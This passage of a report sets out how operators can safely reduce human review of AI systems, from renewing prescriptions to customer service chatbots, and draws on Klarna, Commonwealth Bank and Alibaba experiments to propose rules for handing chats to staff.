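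The second move leaves most renewals without review, so independent doctors with full health records should do the checking. With an acceptable error rate of 0.125%, each group would need 2,400 cases without an error. Some groups may never have that many patients. The operator should keep those groups under full review or remove them from the service, because good results with blood pressure tablets don't show that the AI is safe with steroids.

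Going back a stage should require less evidence than advancing. A month of unnecessary review costs a few dollars per patient and may cause a short wait, whereas a month of unnoticed errors could put someone in hospital. Waymo went back a stage when it introduced a new vehicle, putting specialists behind the wheel again. After a software update, the operator can first run the new version on past cases and have doctors examine every decision that changed. If few decisions changed, a short period of full review may be enough.

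One serious error need not end the attempt, but it should raise the number of cases required from 2,400 to about 3,800, because the highest plausible error rate with one error among n cases is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n. If the operator fixes the software and restarts the count after each error, the AI may eventually pass by luck. An AI with a serious error rate of 1% has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error, but a 57% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate attempts. Each new attempt should therefore require a longer run without a serious error than the last.

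## Deciding when a customer service AI should hand over to a person

Utah plans to withdraw doctors' review in phases. In customer service, some companies cut staff much faster and soon had to restore some of those jobs. Their experience, along with experiments covering millions of chats, helps show when a support AI should hand over to a person.

### From question to refund

Suppose a customer complains to an online shop that a refund is too small. The AI that Alibaba tested on its Taobao marketplace in August 2024, as described by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, would handle the complaint as follows:

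1. Software sorts the request. Standard problems go to the AI, and the rest go straight to staff.
2. The AI looks up the order and earlier chats to identify the problem.
3. It asks the customer for any missing details.
4. It follows the company's written procedure, a decision tree that specifies the answer or action for each situation.
5. The chat ends, and the customer can rate it from 1 to 5.

During the chat, one program checks for signs of frustration and another checks whether the request has moved beyond what the AI can handle. Either can pass the chat to the worker supervising it, who can also step in unprompted. This arrangement keeps a human on the loop, although the workers were handling about three chats at once and could not follow each one closely.

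In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 yuan but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer kept asking, and a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. If the customer had given up after the AI's reply, the shop's records would have shown a short chat that needed no staff.

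### Contained and resolved

Operators call a chat contained if it ends without a human agent taking part, and resolved if the customer's problem is fixed. Software can count contained chats immediately, but it may take days to find out whether a problem was fixed, so operators may be tempted to judge their AI by containment.

Suppose a shop gets 10,000 new requests a month. Each starts with an AI chat that costs $0.50, and passing it to an employee costs another $6. Customers whose problem the AI doesn't solve come back and go straight to an employee, and these chats cost $9 each because the customer has to explain everything again and is often angry. To save money, the shop then makes the "talk to a person" button harder to find.

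| | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Requests contained | 5,000 (50%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Contained and resolved | 4,500 | 4,700 |
| Customers who come back | 500 | 2,300 |
| Cost of AI chats | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of staff, first contact | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost of staff, returning customers | $4,500 | $20,700 |
| Total cost | $39,500 | $43,700 |

Containment rises by 20 percentage points, but the AI resolves only 200 more requests and the total cost rises by $4,200. A manager who sees only the containment rate and the cost of first contacts would think the change had worked.

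The example assumes that every customer with an unresolved problem comes back. If more than about a quarter gave up instead, the shop would save money by hiding the button, and the customers would bear the loss. Repeat contacts don't count customers who give up, so the shop also needs an expert to check a sample of the chats that the AI didn't hand over to a person.

Repeat contacts are also common when people handle the requests. In an experiment with Alibaba's human support staff, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). An operator should therefore compare its AI's repeat-contact rate with the rate for similar requests that staff handled.

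### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched its AI assistant in February 2024. The company soon said the assistant did the work of 700 employees and had cut the average resolution time from 11 minutes to two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the cost-cutting had gone too far (Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025)). He said a focus on cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

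The new group of freelance support workers had only two members when *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported on it, although news reports described the change as a reversal. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". The assistant's share of the work then grew, from two thirds of enquiries in May 2025 (Customer Experience Dive, 2025) to 80% of customer service chats, according to *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (WhiteSight, 2026), a consultancy's analysis based on Klarna's annual report and press releases. Klarna seems to have restored access to a person while automating more of its chats.

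Klarna said in November 2025 that the assistant had saved $60 million, but its customer service and operations costs had risen from $42 million to $50 million a quarter over the previous year. The saving could still be real, because Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Those costs include operations as well as customer service, and some of the fall could have come from other changes.

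Klarna's claims about quality are harder to assess. It said customers were as satisfied with the AI as with a human agent, but the AI probably gets the easier questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat issues since the launch, which is better evidence that the AI resolves problems if customers were still asking about the same kinds of things.

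In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to triage incoming calls. On 21 August it reversed the decision, saying that the roles were not redundant and that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Cootamundra Herald). Calls had increased after the launch, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. But the bank's staff had also campaigned against the cuts for weeks, and their union called the reversal a "major win" (Information Age). The case shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but it doesn't show how well the bot worked.

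Suppose 8,000 of a company's 10,000 monthly requests take staff five minutes each and the other 2,000 take 20 minutes. If an AI resolves all the five-minute requests, it removes 80% of the requests but only half of the work. If the company then cuts 80% of its staff, it will have far too few people left to handle the rest.

The work left for staff may also suit fewer of them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and passed the rest to 40 salespeople. The less skilled salespeople took longer because their remaining cases were harder, and they reported stress and lower morale, while the more skilled ones reported greater motivation and satisfaction.

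Other companies have continued to automate without a reported reversal. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes AI tools for the cosmetics company's advisers and shoppers. Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Customers of L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can track orders and get answers from the AI. The 64% is a reduction in time per case, so it doesn't show whether more problems are resolved. But order tracking is a sensible task to automate fully, because the answer is already in the courier's records and a mistake rarely does much harm.

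### AI that advises support staff

An operator can also keep a person in every chat and have the AI suggest replies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company that introduced such a tool. Workers received it at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the tool was temporarily unavailable, workers were still more productive than they had been before they started using it. This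 suggests that they had learned from the tool rather than lost skill by relying on it.

The Alibaba experiment by Ni and colleagues found smaller effects. Alibaba randomly chose which of 5,940 new support workers got an AI that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access to the AI shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of 5, partly because workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Access had no measurable effect on repeat contacts overall, but among workers who had the highest ratings beforehand, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

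Both studies suggest giving the tool to new staff first and making it optional for the most skilled. Ni and colleagues' results also show that customers can be happier with a chat but no less likely to need another.

### AI that answers customers directly

Alibaba's later experiment, by Wang and colleagues, is more relevant to handovers because the AI itself talked to customers. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI on standard requests while still handling the others themselves. The remaining 345 handled all requests without the AI.

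On standard requests, the AI made chats about 16% shorter but lowered ratings by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but a version of the analysis using hourly data found a similar rise that was statistically significant. Workers with the AI got slightly better ratings on the requests they handled themselves, apparently because they switched between chats less often. Because standard requests made up only 6% of the total, this gain offset the lower ratings on them, and average ratings across all chats did not clearly change.

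Wang and colleagues then compared the AI's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software escalated a request the AI couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
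| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower, possibly by chance | 0.52 lower |
| Software escalated because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

The lengths in the table are converted from logarithms, so they don't match the percentages in the paper, which reports a logarithmic change of −0.646 as a 64.6% reduction.

Handovers worked well when the request was too difficult for the AI. The chat took longer, but the customer was about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. Handovers worked badly once the customer was frustrated. They came later in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought such chats were beyond repair. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid workers by volume for these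 standard requests and tied a quality bonus to other requests.

The comparison probably overstates the harm from late handovers. The researchers matched chats partly by how upset the customer seemed in the first message. But a chat counted as frustrated only if the customer became upset later, and many of the matched chats probably went smoothly. To measure the effect of timing properly, Alibaba would have to randomly vary how early its software hands chats over to a person.

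This bias can't explain the low ratings for chats the AI finished alone, since those chats don't include the customers whose frustration triggered a handover. Customers who dealt only with the AI came back no more often than those who had dealt with a person, but they rated the chat almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. Only about one in six of these chats received a rating, so the customers who rated them may not be typical.

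The AI dates from 2024, and a newer one would probably finish more chats and write better replies. But many customers are still wary, as the 15% figure in ACI Worldwide's British poll suggests.

Customers may respond differently when the alternative is no help at all. In an experiment at a large online retailer, reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help. Neither returns nor customer ratings got worse. Two of the researchers were consultants for the retailer and a third was an employee. The result supports using AI for questions that a company would never pay staff to answer, but it doesn't show that AI can replace staff who already answer customers' questions.

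### Rules for handing over

A shop could start with the rules below and adjust the numbers using its own records.

| Trigger | Starting rule |
|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Hand over at the first request, after at most one question about the topic |
| Low confidence | Hand over if no written procedure fits, or if the AI's estimated chance of failure is above 20% |
| Money | An employee approves refunds above $100, or above $200 per customer in a year |
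| Signs of distress | Hand over immediately for fraud, bereavement, illness or danger, and at the first clear sign of frustration |
| Repeated failure | Hand over after two failed answers, or if the customer returns about the same problem within seven days |

A request for a person should override the other rules, even if the AI is confident that it can help. The AI can ask one question to help the shop choose the right employee, but it shouldn't ask the customer to try the AI again. Siemiatkowski has also called human customer service "a VIP thing", according to ITPro. If that means reserving staff for the most valuable customers, it is a poor rule, because someone who spends little but is missing a refund may need a person more than a big spender who is tracking a parcel. When no employee is available, the AI should give a time for a callback and keep the case open, and the shop shouldn't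 count the chat as contained.

The 20% limit is the cost of handing over divided by the cost of a failure. Handing over costs $6. If the AI continues and fails, the customer comes back, which costs $9 in staff time. On staff costs alone, the shop should hand over only when the chance of failure is above two thirds. But a failure also wastes the customer's time and may lose the shop future sales. If those losses are worth $21, each failure costs $30 and the limit falls to 6/30, or 20%. Before using this limit, the shop must check the AI's estimates of failure against past chats.

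The payment system should enforce the refund limits, so that a customer can't talk the AI out of them. The limits apply only to payments, so they don't stop the AI from wrongly refusing a $30 refund. For that reason, the shop should also send refusals to an employee, as in the earlier refund example.

Distress is harder to recognise than a request for a person or a large refund. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI that questions distressed customers and decides where to send them. More than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made, but it could still miss up to one in ten of the customers who needed a person. A customer who is being defrauded can lose far more than the $6 cost of a handover, so the shop should accept many unnecessary handovers to avoid missing one that is needed. A rule to hand over bereaved customers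 would have sent Jake Moffatt to an Air Canada employee before the chatbot misinformed him about the fare.

Counting failed answers can reveal frustration before the customer expresses it. In the refund chat from Taobao, the customer disputed the AI's answer and asked about the money again. Two such messages are enough reason to hand over, however polite they are. The employee should receive the order details, the chat so far and a note of what the AI has tried, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The shop should pay staff at least as well for resolving these chats as for closing easy ones.

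To check the rules, the shop can have an expert investigate 300 randomly chosen contained chats a month. In the earlier example with the hidden button, where a third of contained requests were unresolved, a sample that size would give an estimate of roughly 28% to 38%. An AI could do some of this work, such as checking whether the shop paid a refund, but a person should judge whether the customer was upset. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated scores agreed with human ones 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

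The shop can then test one rule at a time. For example, it could randomly assign half its customers to be handed over after one failed answer and the other half after two, then compare the total cost per resolved problem, including repeat contacts. If the earlier handover costs a little more but leaves far fewer problems unresolved, the shop should keep it, even though the AI will handle fewer conversations without a person.
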